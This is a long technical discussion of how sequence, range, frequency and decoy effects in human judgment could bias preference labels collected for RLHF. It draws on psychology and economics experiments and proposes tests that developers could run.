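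Other findings are harder to reconcile. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the assimilation to people pressing the same key again, because the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.16 when students spoke their ratings (p = 0.057). Chang and colleagues had 24 students watch the first photograph for a red dot instead of rating it, and the students still rated the next photograph 0.15 standard deviations higher after a liked one. Repeating an answer can't explain that increase, although it was barely significant (p = 0.048).

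Some changes to the task weaken carry-over. When Huang and colleagues showed students the average rating of each face after they had answered, the coefficients fell to 0.14 and −0.07. They describe the contrast as eliminated in their abstract, but −0.07 was still significant. When faces alternated with ringtones, the previous ringtone had no effect on the rating of a face, while the previous answer still had a small effect (0.07). Mixing different kinds of prompt might similarly reduce carry-over between preference labels, but participants in these experiments did not read long texts.

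### The repeated-sequence test

None of this says how much of an annotator's inconsistency comes from the sequence. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, measured it with a test that anyone collecting labels can copy:

1. Each person rates a set of items in a random order.
2. The person rates them again in the same order, and again in a new order. Half the people do the new order first.
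3. For every item, subtract each repeat rating from the first rating.
4. Calculate the variance of these differences for the same-order repeat and for the new-order repeat, and divide the first by the second. Call the ratio F.

In the same-order repeat, every item follows the same neighbour as before, so the neighbour's influence cancels in the subtraction and only random error remains. In the new order it doesn't cancel. If random error has variance σ² and carry-over has variance κ², the two variances are 2σ² and 2σ² + 2κ², so

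1 − F = κ² / (σ² + κ²)

This is the share of a person's inconsistency that comes from the sequence. Pombo and colleagues ran the test with about 50 people for each of four sets of 75 images and also fitted a regression like the one above.

| Images | F | Share from sequence | Effect of previous answer | Effect of previous item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | 0.945 | 5.5% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
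| Sunsets | 1.00 | 0% | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| One model in a photo shoot | 0.89 | 11% | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Ellipses, rated for how squashed they looked | 0.80 | 20% | 0.22 | −0.09 |

For the varied photographs, neither the 5.5% nor the two effects could be distinguished from zero. Carry-over grew as the images became more alike, but even for near-identical fashion shots, about nine-tenths of the inconsistency was unrelated to earlier comparisons. A batch of unrelated prompts is probably like the varied photographs, while a batch of 75 poems about goldfish is probably more like the fashion shots.

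The test missed carry-over for the sunsets, where F was 1.00 even though the regression found clear assimilation to the previous answer. People's answers vary from round to round even when the order is the same, and any carry-over from that variation does not cancel out. F therefore gives a lower bound on carry-over.

Memory is a fairly small problem when people rate several images. Remembering an earlier answer roughly halved the spread of people's ratings when they rated a single image repeatedly, but reduced it by only about a tenth when they rated nine or more images.

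The test is simpler with binary preference labels. The squared difference between two labels is 1 if the annotator switched and 0 otherwise, so F is the switching rate when pairs are repeated in the same order divided by the rate when they are repeated in a new order. If annotators switch on 18% of pairs in the same order and 20% in a new one, F is 0.9 and the sequence accounts for a tenth of the switching. The two responses in each pair have to stay in the same positions throughout, or the order effect within pairs will get mixed in. Telling 18% from 20% takes roughly 3,000 pairs, each judged three times. The margin of error should come from resampling whole annotators, because one person's answers are not independent.

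### From single ratings to pairs

Participants in all these experiments judged one item at a time, and much of the carry-over found there should cancel out when two items are compared. If a superb sonnet makes both of the goldfish poems that follow it look 0.3 points worse, the gap between them stays the same. Carry-over changes a preference label only if it affects the two responses differently.

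It could do so through the slot, if the annotator tends to click the same side again. It could also do so through a feature that only one response has. After five rhyming poems, a sixth may be tiresome, which hurts poem A and leaves the looser poem B alone. Both can go into the order model from the previous section. With length as the feature,

log-odds of choosing the first response = r₁ − r₂ + g + a·s + b·D·M

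Here s is 1 if the annotator chose the first slot on the previous pair and −1 otherwise. D is how much longer the first response is than the second, and M is how long the previous pair's responses were relative to the batch average. A positive a means the annotator tends to choose the same side again. A negative b indicates contrast, where seeing long responses makes a long response in the next pair less appealing. Adding a term c·D·C separates the effect of the previous choice from that of the previous responses, where C is 1 if the annotator chose the longer response last time and −1 if not. An annotator who always favors the first slot or longer responses will produce a positive a or c without any carry-over, so g and the general preference for length need a separate value for each annotator.

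Earlier questions about the same item can also affect judgments. In 2022, Beck and colleagues had people label tweets as hate speech and as offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, a drop of 0.30 in log-odds. The share labelled offensive hardly changed (35.4% and 33.8%).

A shift in how bad a tweet must be to count as hate speech would cancel out in a comparison, for the same reason as the sonnet's effect. But many annotation forms ask for ratings of accuracy, helpfulness or style before the overall choice, as HelpSteer2-Preference did. A question about accuracy might lead annotators to give accuracy more weight, which would favour the more accurate response. Beck and colleagues' result is a good reason to randomise the order of such questions and compare the resulting choices, but it doesn't show how large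 the effect on pairs would be.

### When carry-over becomes an artifact

Suppose every annotator gets an independent random sequence, and the previous pair adds 0.4 to poem A's log-odds half the time and subtracts 0.4 the other half. If A's true lead is 1 in log-odds, A wins 80% of the time after a pair that helps it and 65% after one that hurts it. The average is 72%, which gives a fitted gap of 0.96. Carry-over adds noise and shrinks the gap slightly, but favours neither poem.

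If every annotator works through the same queue, and the preceding pair always helps A, the fitted gap is 1.4 however many annotators the developer hires. With ten different fixed queues, the carry-over would typically leave an error of about 0.13 (0.4 divided by the square root of ten), because it would average out over ten different preceding pairs. The error depends on the number of different queues, however many people work through each. The developer could detect the problem by comparing how often annotators chose A in each queue, provided there was a record of which pair came before.

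Random sequences can't remove the effects of anything they all have in common, such as annotators' working conditions or the spread of quality in the batch, which the next section covers.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to stressful or distressing work changes what annotators prefer. They expect strained annotators to favour responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. The strain might come from distressing prompts in the preference work, or from content moderation they also do for the same contractor.

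Their arithmetic shows why this would not average out. If a fraction f of labels comes from annotators in the altered state, and that state raises a response's share by δ, the overall share rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even pair becomes 53–47, which adds 0.12 to the fitted gap. This holds even if the annotators' states are independent, as long as they shift labels in the same direction. Shared conditions also make annotators' answers correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size. If annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 of them provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

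All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any effect, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and little from preference labelling. The closest evidence among the rating experiments is indirect. Alais, Burr and Carlson (2024), in *Positive serial dependence in ratings of food images for appeal and calories*, found that the previous picture influenced ratings of appeal less in hungrier people. A person's state can therefore be associated with the strength of carry-over, but this is far from showing that distress changes which chatbot response people choose.

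The proposed audit would use a company's annotator records to check whether the preference for validating responses grows with the share of sensitive prompts an annotator has recently seen, and whether it changes within sessions. If labels stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the carry-over hypothesis loses support.

Outsiders lack those records, so the proposed pilot would instead compare outputs from three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, on 200 prompts ranging from grief to factual questions. This could show whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but it could not test the claim about people, because GPT-4o, an AI model, rated the newly generated comparisons in Tulu's preference tuning. A direct test would compare annotators' choices under neutral and stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say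 such a test would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

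## Estimating range and frequency effects

After reading fifty responses, an annotator has a sense of how good and how bad the responses in a batch get, and this can affect the next judgment. Psychologists have a formula that predicts the effect on ratings well. It is less clear what the formula implies for a choice between two responses, and this depends on whether the choice involves one quality or several.

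### The range-frequency formula

The psychologist Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, treats a rating as a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the range value, which is 0 for the lowest item in the context, 1 for the highest and 0.5 for an item halfway between them. F is the frequency value, the item's rank rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Wedell and Pettibone (1999), in *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, calculate it as (rank − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of items. Estimates of the weight w are usually near 0.5. J also runs from 0 to 1, and stretching it to fit the rating scale gives the predicted rating.

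Suppose an annotator gets five responses whose true qualities are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100. The response of quality 60 lies halfway between the worst and the best, so R is 0.5. It is better than three of the other four, so F is 0.75. With w at 0.5, J is the average of R and F, 0.625, which corresponds to 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Another annotator gets the same response in a batch of 20, 60, 80, 90 and 100. It is still halfway up the range but now ranks second from the bottom, so F is 1/4, J is 0.375 and the rating is 2.5. The rating is a full point lower because the other responses in this batch are better.

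In this second batch, the response of quality 80 gets 3.5. A developer who derived preference labels by comparing ratings across the two batches would therefore record a tie between a response of quality 60 and one of quality 80. An annotator who saw both in the same batch would have ranked them correctly.

Parducci lists ten published comparisons of ratings, covering judgments such as the sweetness of drinks and the size of squares. In all ten, an item near the middle of the range got a lower rating when high values were more common. The drop ran from 0.11 to 0.42 of the scale and averaged 0.23, or about one point on a five-point scale.

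The formula also predicts the average rating of a whole batch:

average J = 0.5 + w × (mean − midpoint) / range

Parducci tested this with small cash prizes. Some participants won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly the larger amounts, while others won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly the smaller ones. Both groups won 14 cents on average. For the first group, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (14 − 11) / 20 = 0.575, or 4.45 on the seven-point satisfaction scale. For the second, it gives 3.55. The actual average ratings were 4.5 and 3.4.

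By the same arithmetic, raising half of the 21-cent prizes to 30 cents would lower average satisfaction to about 4.0, because every other prize would then look smaller. A few brilliant responses could likewise lower a batch's average rating, so average ratings from separate batches are a poor way to compare two policies.

Estimating w takes two batches with the same worst and best items but different crowding in between. The range value of a shared item is then the same in both and cancels out:

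1 − w = (J₁ − J₂) / (F₁ − F₂)

In the example this is 0.25 / 0.5, so w is 0.5. If real annotators gave the response 3.3 and 2.7 instead, the difference in J would be 0.15 and w would be 0.7. The calculation needs only the ranks of the responses, not their exact qualities, but it assumes that annotators use the whole scale, giving the worst response a 1 and the best a 5.

### Six theories of salary satisfaction

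Two simpler explanations are that people compare each item only with the average, or that they consider only its rank. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) tested these and four others in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*. Participants read a list of what people doing the same job earned, then rated how happy they would be with each salary.

In the first experiment, both lists had 22 salaries and ran from $40,000 to $52,000, but the salaries bunched in different places. A salary of $46,000 was 14th from the bottom in one list and 9th in the other. Participants liked it more in the list where it ranked higher. Comparing it with the average would not predict this, because that list also had a slightly higher average.

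The second experiment kept the ranks of 13 salaries fixed and changed the ends of the list. The lowest salary was $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was $52,000 or $70,000. Both ends affected the ratings of all 13 salaries, although a theory based only on rank predicts no change. The same pay difference had the largest effect on ratings in the narrowest range.

| Theory | What a judgment depends on | Fits the rank experiment | Fits the endpoint experiment |
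|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation level | Distance from a weighted average of past and present items | No | No |
| Correlation-regression | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | No | Roughly |
| Inferred distribution | Rank in a bell curve that people infer from the mean and the extremes | No | Roughly |
| Ensemble | Position between the mean and the nearer extreme | No | Partly |
| Decision by sampling | Rank among items that come to mind | Yes | No |
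| Range-frequency | Position in the range, and rank | Yes | Yes |

(Birnbaum and Rouvere attach w to F instead of R. At 0.5 this makes no difference, but it matters when comparing other values of w across papers.)

The formula predicted the pattern of the effects better than their size. Average ratings in the first experiment ran from 1.6 to 5.6 rather than the predicted 1 to 7, and the endpoints made less difference than expected. Birnbaum and Rouvere explain this by proposing that people also bring their own context. Participants with higher incomes rated the same salaries lower. Of the 325 people in the first experiment, 34 gave every salary the lowest rating and 14 the highest. Some commented that nobody could live on so little, and others that the pay was unbelievably high.

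Annotators presumably also compare responses with ones they have seen outside the batch. Someone who uses the strongest chatbots every day may find a whole batch mediocre, and the range of quality within it may then affect their judgments less.

### What a batch can do to a direct choice

If annotators compare two responses on a single quality, and more of that quality is always better, the better response has a higher range value and at least as high a frequency value. Its J is therefore higher in any batch, so changing the batch can't reverse the choice.

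The batch can still change how large the gap between two responses appears. In an evenly spaced batch running from 0 to 100, responses of quality 60 and 80 differ by 0.2 in J. If the batch runs from 50 to 100, they differ by 0.4. An annotator who answers "about the same" for any gap below 0.3 would call them a tie in the wide batch but pick a winner in the narrow one. On a form with degrees of preference, "slightly better" in the wide batch might become "much better" in the narrow one.

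The share of annotators choosing the better response could also change. Suppose the log-odds of choosing it are five times the gap in J. Annotators would then choose it 73% of the time in the wide batch and 88% in the narrow one, and the fitted Bradley-Terry gap would double from 1 to 2 although neither response had changed. This assumes that people's random error stays the same size on the J scale. If the error grew in proportion to the gap, the share would stay at 73%.

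Many features of a response are best in moderation, and for these the rest of the batch can reverse a choice between two responses, even on a single scale. For example, if an annotator prefers whichever response is closest to the middle of the batch's length range, they will choose a 200-word response over a 400-word one when the batch runs from 50 to 450 words, but the 400-word response when it runs from 100 to 700.

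Wedell and Pettibone found this kind of reversal with simple drawings of faces. They had 102 students rate faces that differed in the gap between the eyes or the width of the nose. Everyone saw the same seven target faces, mixed with seven others that had either very narrow or very wide features.

The students rated the target features as 1.2 to 1.3 points wider, on a nine-point scale, when the other faces were narrow. Wedell and Pettibone modelled these ratings using only the range part of the formula, because range and rank were too closely related in this design to separate. The model explained 99.8% of the variation in the average ratings.

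Pleasantness ratings changed more. Among faces with narrow eye gaps, the students rated a face with a fairly narrow gap 7.2 and one with a medium gap 5.7. Among faces with wide gaps, they rated the same two faces 4.8 and 7.2. The face they rated most pleasant was always close to the middle of what they had seen.

The reversal carried over to choices. In a test with 120 other students, each picked the most pleasant of three faces: a fairly narrow one, a medium one, and a third that was either very narrow or very wide. When the third face was very narrow, 76% chose the fairly narrow face and 18% the medium one. When it was very wide, 41% chose the fairly narrow face and 55% the medium one. Wedell and Pettibone caution that results from schematic faces may not apply to real ones. They may not apply to chatbot responses either, but a developer who uses preference labels to tune length or formality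 has reason to check whether they do.

### Trading one quality against another

Most choices between chatbot responses involve more than one quality. Suppose response P scores 70 for accuracy and 40 for style, while Q scores 60 for both. For simplicity, we ignore rank and assume the annotator converts each score into a range value, then adds each response's two values with equal weight.

| Responses in the batch | P | Q | Choice |
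|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 0 to 100, style from 0 to 100 | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Q |
| Accuracy from 50 to 75, style from 0 to 100 | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | P |

P is ahead by 10 points on accuracy, which counts as 10 divided by the width of the accuracy range. Q is ahead by 20 points on style, which counts as 0.2 in both batches. P therefore wins whenever the accuracy range is narrower than 50 points.

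Crowding can have the same effect without any change in the range. If 40% of the batch has an accuracy between 60 and 70, P's lead in rank is 0.4. With w at 0.5, P's lead on accuracy is 0.25, which is more than Q's lead of 0.2 on style if the style scores are evenly spaced.

Mellers and Cooke (1996), in *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement*, produced reversals of this kind with apartments that differed in monthly rent and distance from campus. In one context the rents were similar and the distances varied widely, and in the other the opposite was true. Preferences between the same two apartments reversed from one context to the other, and also when people rated the apartments' attractiveness instead of choosing between them. Mellers and Cooke's 1994 experiments had already suggested that a given difference counts for more when the range is narrow, as P's lead in accuracy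 does here.

Other researchers looked for range effects and mostly didn't find them. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes experiments from 1991 in which Beattie and Baron found that range did not affect several trade-offs. The exceptions were mainly quantities such as exam grades, whose meaning depends on how everyone else did. Another 1991 study, of hypothetical car purchases, found range effects only among novice buyers. This suggests that range matters most when people have no independent sense of what a difference is worth. Annotators may lack that sense when they judge style, or accuracy in a field they don't know.

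Baron also points out a confound. In the experiments on both sides, a wider range came with a higher maximum, and people often judge a difference as a proportion of the total. Many would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 jacket. In Baron's own experiment, 53 people valued an hour's travel at nearly twice as much money for a television as for a CD player a third the price. An experiment on response quality can avoid this problem by keeping the top of the range fixed and moving the bottom. With accuracy running from 0 to 75 instead of 50 to 75, Q wins again, by 1.40 to 1.33.

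### When a wider range counts for more

Some economists predict the opposite, that people pay most attention to whatever varies most. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested both predictions by asking people to rank four work contracts, with a one-in-ten chance of having to do one. Contract B paid £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images, and contract C paid £2.70 for 12 images. The other two contracts, one clearly better and one clearly worse, widened the range of either the pay or the workload.

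If a wide range makes differences seem smaller, widening the range of pay should make C's extra 50p less attractive and push people towards B. An earlier experiment with a very similar design had found a shift towards B of about 10 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues, with about 400 people in each condition, found almost no shift when the contracts had two attributes. They then found the opposite effect, a shift away from B, when they added two more kinds of task to each contract, and again when they offered a bonus for answering the two-attribute version within 30 seconds.

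| Contracts | Ranked B above C, wide range of workload | Ranked B above C, wide range of pay | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and one task | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.04 |
| Pay and three tasks | 43.4% | 30.5% | 0.56 |
| Pay and one task, with time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.38 |

In the last two rows, people gave more weight to whichever attribute had the wider range. The shift of 0.56 is several times the 0.13 lean towards the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference.

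Chatbot responses differ in far more than four ways, and many annotators work quickly. If annotators behave like the people in those two conditions, narrowing the range of accuracy would make them care less about it, and Q would beat P by more than before. But these participants read exact numbers off a screen, while an annotator has to work out how accurate a response is before weighing accuracy against anything else. A developer should therefore measure the direction of the range's effect before correcting for it.

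### Perceived value or use of the scale

Someone who rates a response 2.5 instead of 3.5 may think it is worse, or may be saving the high numbers for better responses. If context changes only how people use the scale, a developer who collects choices rather than ratings can ignore the effect.

Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They had students rate the darkness of dot patterns. Six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, appeared among either mostly sparse or mostly dense ones. The ratings for 12 and 18 dots were further apart than those for 60 and 90 when most patterns were sparse, and closer together when most were dense.

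Mellers and Birnbaum then asked 80 other students to directly judge the difference in darkness between two patterns. If context had changed how dark the patterns looked, the order of these differences should have changed. It stayed almost the same, which suggests that context had affected only how people used the rating scale.

But the result changed when Mellers and Birnbaum had students compare two different qualities. Another 157 students judged whether the size of a circle exceeded the darkness of a dot pattern, and by how much. The range and spacing of the dot patterns did change the values that the students' answers implied. Mellers and Birnbaum propose that people first place each item among others of its own kind, then compare the two positions. Adding up range values for accuracy and style, as in the example of P and Q, follows the same idea.

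It isn't always clear what counts as the same kind. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, had 160 students rate the overall performance of hypothetical classmates from one or two exam scores. The other scores in the class changed the ratings, but not the underlying values of the scores or how the students ranked the classmates. Both exams had the same spread of scores, however, and Mellers and Birnbaum note that two exams with very different spreads might have behaved like darkness and size.

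In *Prospect Relativity*, Stewart, Chater and colleagues found evidence that context changes how much people think a gamble is worth. They asked 16 students to value gambles such as "60% chance of £400" by picking one of four amounts. These were either all below or all above the average value given by another group, who could name any amount. The students' choices were spread over the four options in much the same way whether the amounts were low or high. People with a fixed value in mind should mostly have picked the highest of the low amounts or the lowest of the high ones.

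In a second version, each person got low amounts for some gambles and high amounts for others. Their choices then leaned towards the amount nearest the free valuation, but they still chose it less than half the time. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from people learning to fit their answers to the amounts on offer, but not all of it.

A list of four amounts is a kind of response scale, so these results alone don't show whether context changes how people value a gamble or only how they use the scale. An earlier study that Stewart and colleagues describe supports the second explanation, because the surrounding gambles had a large effect on how attractive people rated a gamble but hardly any on the price they would pay for it. The better evidence for the first is that the other gambles on offer also strongly influenced which gamble people chose, since choosing doesn't involve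 a response scale.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Choosing between gambles means trading the chance of winning against the amount, and Mellers and Birnbaum also found that context changes values when people compare different kinds of quality. The results for faces are consistent with this, even though the faces differed in only one feature. If the students had only been using the scale differently, they would have had to give the higher pleasantness rating to the face they liked less.

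Range effects should therefore have fairly little influence on choices when annotators judge a single quality where more is always better, such as the number of correct answers. They are a greater risk when annotators weigh accuracy against tone, the kind of judgment developers most need people for.

### Narrower sets of images and voices

Range effects also appear with richer material than dots and wages. In Wagemans, Damiano and Van Geert's *All set! Set effects on subjective ratings of various stimulus attributes* (2025), 1,839 people rated 810 images from nine categories, including fractals, textures, scenes and paintings. Some saw 90 images from one category, and others saw ten from each of the nine.

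Wagemans and colleagues call the resulting differences "set effects". In the mixed sets, categories that people generally rated low got even lower ratings, and those generally rated high got even higher ones. In the single-category sets, the averages moved towards the middle. The effect was stronger for beauty, pleasure and interest than for order and complexity, so ratings of a poem's charm may be more vulnerable to set effects than ratings of its structure.

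Ratings varied less in a narrow set than in the mixed sets, so people didn't adjust completely to the narrow set. If everyone had stretched the scale to fit the images in front of them, the spread would have been about the same in both. Like the salary results, this suggests that the basic formula overstates the effect when people bring standards from elsewhere.

Speech researchers use the term "range-equalizing bias" for listeners' tendency to use the whole rating scale however good or bad the samples are. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this bias by repeating an earlier test of 187 systems with smaller and smaller groups of the best ones. New listeners rated the speech on a scale from 1 to 5.

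| Systems in the test | Largest drop in a system's average rating | Significant differences among the top 11 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | – | 2 |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 |

In the original test, no listener gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many samples a 1. But these listeners still gave more high ratings than low ones, so they also kept some absolute standard.

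Systems chosen for their high scores tend to score slightly lower when retested. But each original average came from 304 ratings, so random error would usually be around a tenth of a point, far less than the largest drops. The growing number of significant differences is harder to interpret, because some of the smaller tests collected more ratings per system, and a test with fewer systems involves fewer comparisons. More ratings can't explain the first increase, from 2 to 11, because the test with 93 systems collected only 128 ratings per system.

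The order of the top systems also changed. The correlation between their original ranking and their new one fell from 0.83 in the test with 93 systems to 0.31 in the test with 11. Only systems that did not differ significantly in the original test changed places, so the wide test had probably been too coarse to rank them. A narrow range therefore helps people distinguish similar items, but the size of a difference no longer means what it did in the wider test.

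### Batches from an improving policy

Developers often collect preference labels in rounds, each using responses from the latest policy. As the policy improves, its worst responses disappear. If its best responses improve more slowly, for example because they were already correct, the range of quality narrows with each round.

Suppose quality runs from 20 to 80 in an early round and from 50 to 80 in a later one, with the responses evenly spaced in both. A 10-point difference in quality produces a difference in J of 0.17 in the early round and 0.33 in the later one. If the log-odds are again five times the gap in J, the better response wins 70% of the time in the early round and 84% in the later one. A reward model trained on both rounds would therefore be fitted to two different win rates for the same difference in quality.

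This is an inference from the formula and from experiments on other kinds of judgment. None of those experiments compares labels from successive versions of a policy. The nearest evidence is from Cooper and Yamagishi, who suspect that speech researchers have been narrowing the range unintentionally. Published ratings for the speech system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, as the systems rated alongside it improved. Cooper and Yamagishi stress that these tests also differed in listeners, sentences and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

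The inference could fail in several ways. Experienced annotators may remember the bad responses from earlier rounds and keep using them as a reference. In open-ended tasks such as poetry, the best responses may improve as fast as the worst, so the range moves up without narrowing. Tuning may also improve some qualities more than others. If accuracy becomes uniform while style still varies, the trade-off between them could shift, and the experiments give conflicting results on which quality would gain weight.

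### Measuring the effect in preference labels

A direct test randomly assigns annotators to one of two batches. Both contain the same test pairs, but the other responses vary widely in accuracy in one batch and only a little in the other. The most useful test pairs are like P and Q, where each response is better in one respect, because a response that is better in every way should win in either batch. The data can then go into the model

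log-odds of choosing the first response = g + (u + mN)A + (v + nN)S

A and S measure how much the first response exceeds the second in accuracy and style, and g is the order effect. N is 1 for the batch with the narrow range of accuracy and 0 for the batch with the wide range. The weights in the wide batch are u and v, and m and n are the changes in those weights in the narrow batch.

The two changes need to be read together. If u and v both grow by the same proportion, annotators are more consistent in the narrow batch but make the same trade-off. If the weight on accuracy grows relative to the weight on style, a narrow range makes accuracy count for more, as in the example of P and Q, where one point of accuracy is worth one point of style in the wide batch and four in the narrow one. If the relative weight on accuracy falls, annotators are behaving like the people who ranked the more complex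 contracts.

The independent ratings of accuracy and style should all come from one batch, since ratings from separate batches would themselves contain a range effect. The best accuracy should be the same in both batches, for the reason Baron gives. A developer can test crowding instead of range by keeping both ends of the range fixed and changing how many responses fall between the two in each test pair.

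For a pair that splits annotators about evenly, 1,000 labels in each batch give a margin of error of about 0.18 in log-odds, enough to detect either of the larger shifts in the contract experiments. With 100 in each batch, the margin is 0.55, so even the largest shift would be barely detectable.

Annotators also need to see enough of a batch to learn its range before they reach the test pairs. In the face experiment, the students previewed 14 faces for four seconds each, and the effect was already present in their first round of ratings. Long responses may take more practice, so placing the test pairs at several points in the session would help show whether the effect grows. Mixing batches and adding fixed anchor items can reduce the effect, but both change the range annotators see, so they belong in a separate condition.

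## Testing whether the other options change the choice

Three sets of alternatives can affect how an annotator judges a response: the other responses on the screen, the responses the annotator has read recently, and the pool from which the developer draws the pairs. The tests for carry-over and range already cover recent reading. The pool may contain several samples from one policy or answers from twenty different models. Annotators never see all of it, but it determines whether they compare near-copies or very different answers. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that neither a third response on the screen nor the make-up of the pool affects the odds of choosing one response over another.

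### The red bus and the blue bus

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) recounts that the economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 to the independence of irrelevant alternatives with an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers retold it with buses.

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, so the odds between the car and the red bus are 1 to 1. The town then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. If independence holds, those odds must stay the same. The two buses are equally popular, so each of the three options gets a third of the commuters. This would mean that a third of the drivers switched to a bus just because the town added one in a different colour.

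More plausibly, the drivers keep driving and the bus passengers split evenly between the two buses, so the car stays at 50% and each bus gets 25%. The odds of the car against the red bus are now 2 to 1, a shift of 0.69 in log-odds, although nobody has changed their mind about cars or buses.

### Three ways a third response can matter

The same thing could happen with preference labels for P (accuracy 70, style 40) and Q (60 on both) from the range example. Suppose annotators split evenly when they see only these two. The shares below are invented to show the direction of each effect.

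| Third response | Accuracy, style | Effect | Shares of P / Q / third | Odds of P over Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, slightly reworded | 70, 40 | Similarity | 25% / 50% / 25% | 0.5 |
| P with an added mistake and a clumsy opening | 65, 35 | Attraction | 57% / 41% / 2% | 1.4 |
| A precise but barely readable expert answer | 80, 20 | Compromise | 48% / 36% / 16% | 1.3 |

In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles, as the blue bus does. In the attraction effect, the new option is a decoy that is worse than P in every respect but better than Q in one. Hardly anyone picks the decoy, but it makes P more popular. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes P more popular by making it the middle choice.

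All three effects violate independence. The attraction effect also violates regularity, the weaker assumption that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

The reworded copy and the decoy both resemble P, but they shift the odds in opposite directions. Similarity alone can't predict the direction of the shift, because it depends on whether annotators see the third response as a serious rival to P or as a worse version of P.

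### The original decoy experiment

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) had 153 business students choose between products described by two attributes each, in six categories such as cars and restaurants. One six-pack of beer, for example, cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy for the cheaper beer also cost $1.80 but had a rating of 40.

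Adding a decoy raised the share of the product it was meant to help by 9.2 percentage points on average. That product's share rose in 18 of 24 cases, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy itself. For an evenly matched pair, the average rise equals 0.37 in log-odds, nearly three times the lean towards the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a much smaller difference. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier answers. A developer running a similar test should therefore give the two versions to different annotators.

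One explanation, from range-frequency theory, is that the decoy widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, so the better beer's 20-point lead counts for less. Decoys that widened the range helped the target most, by 13 points on average, compared with 4 points for decoys that only filled a gap in the other attribute. But widening the range further made no difference, so range can't be the whole explanation.

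### Decoys without numbers

The attraction effect may depend heavily on options being described in numbers, and annotators don't see responses as pairs of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found a significant attraction effect in four of five comparisons in which numbers described every attribute, but none in 27 studies in which people could taste, touch or see at least one attribute.

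Some of their studies changed only the format. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, sometimes with a 28% chance of $30 as the decoy. The decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37% when the chances appeared as percentages, but only from 34% to 35% when they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel.

Frederick and colleagues replicated an earlier study that combined quality ratings with verbal descriptions, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the descriptions. In another study, people chose between televisions with the picture quality shown in photographs. The decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% (p = 0.03) when people rated the pictures before choosing, but had no significant effect when they rated them afterwards. A form for collecting preference labels might therefore make decoys more effective if it asks for numerical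 ratings before the overall choice. The evidence is mixed, however, because people who estimated the chances from the wheels before choosing a gamble showed no attraction effect.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect requires people to notice that the target is better than the decoy and to be unsure how much of one attribute is worth giving up for the other. Trendl and colleagues then tried to meet such conditions with choices between movies and, as Rath reports, found an effect of zero.

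Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) argue in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* that it matters more whether an attribute is a quantity or a quality than whether it is shown as a number or a picture. People can see that one bottle is twice as big as another, but they can't compare red and green that way. The researchers tested both kinds of attribute with large online samples.

| Choice | What made the decoy worse than the target | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
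|---|---|---|---|
| Large or small bottle of olive oil, large one as target | Less oil in a bottle of the same size | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| Company logos in two typefaces | Uneven letter spacing | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Arrow signs in two colour schemes | A distorted arrow | 40.3% | 31.5% |

The decoy made the target more popular when people judged a quantity, and less popular when they judged qualities. Frederick and colleagues call the reversal a repulsion effect. Under 2% of those who saw a logo or arrow decoy chose it, so this wasn't an ordinary similarity effect. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people put the target and decoy in the same category, so the decoy's flaw makes the target look worse too.

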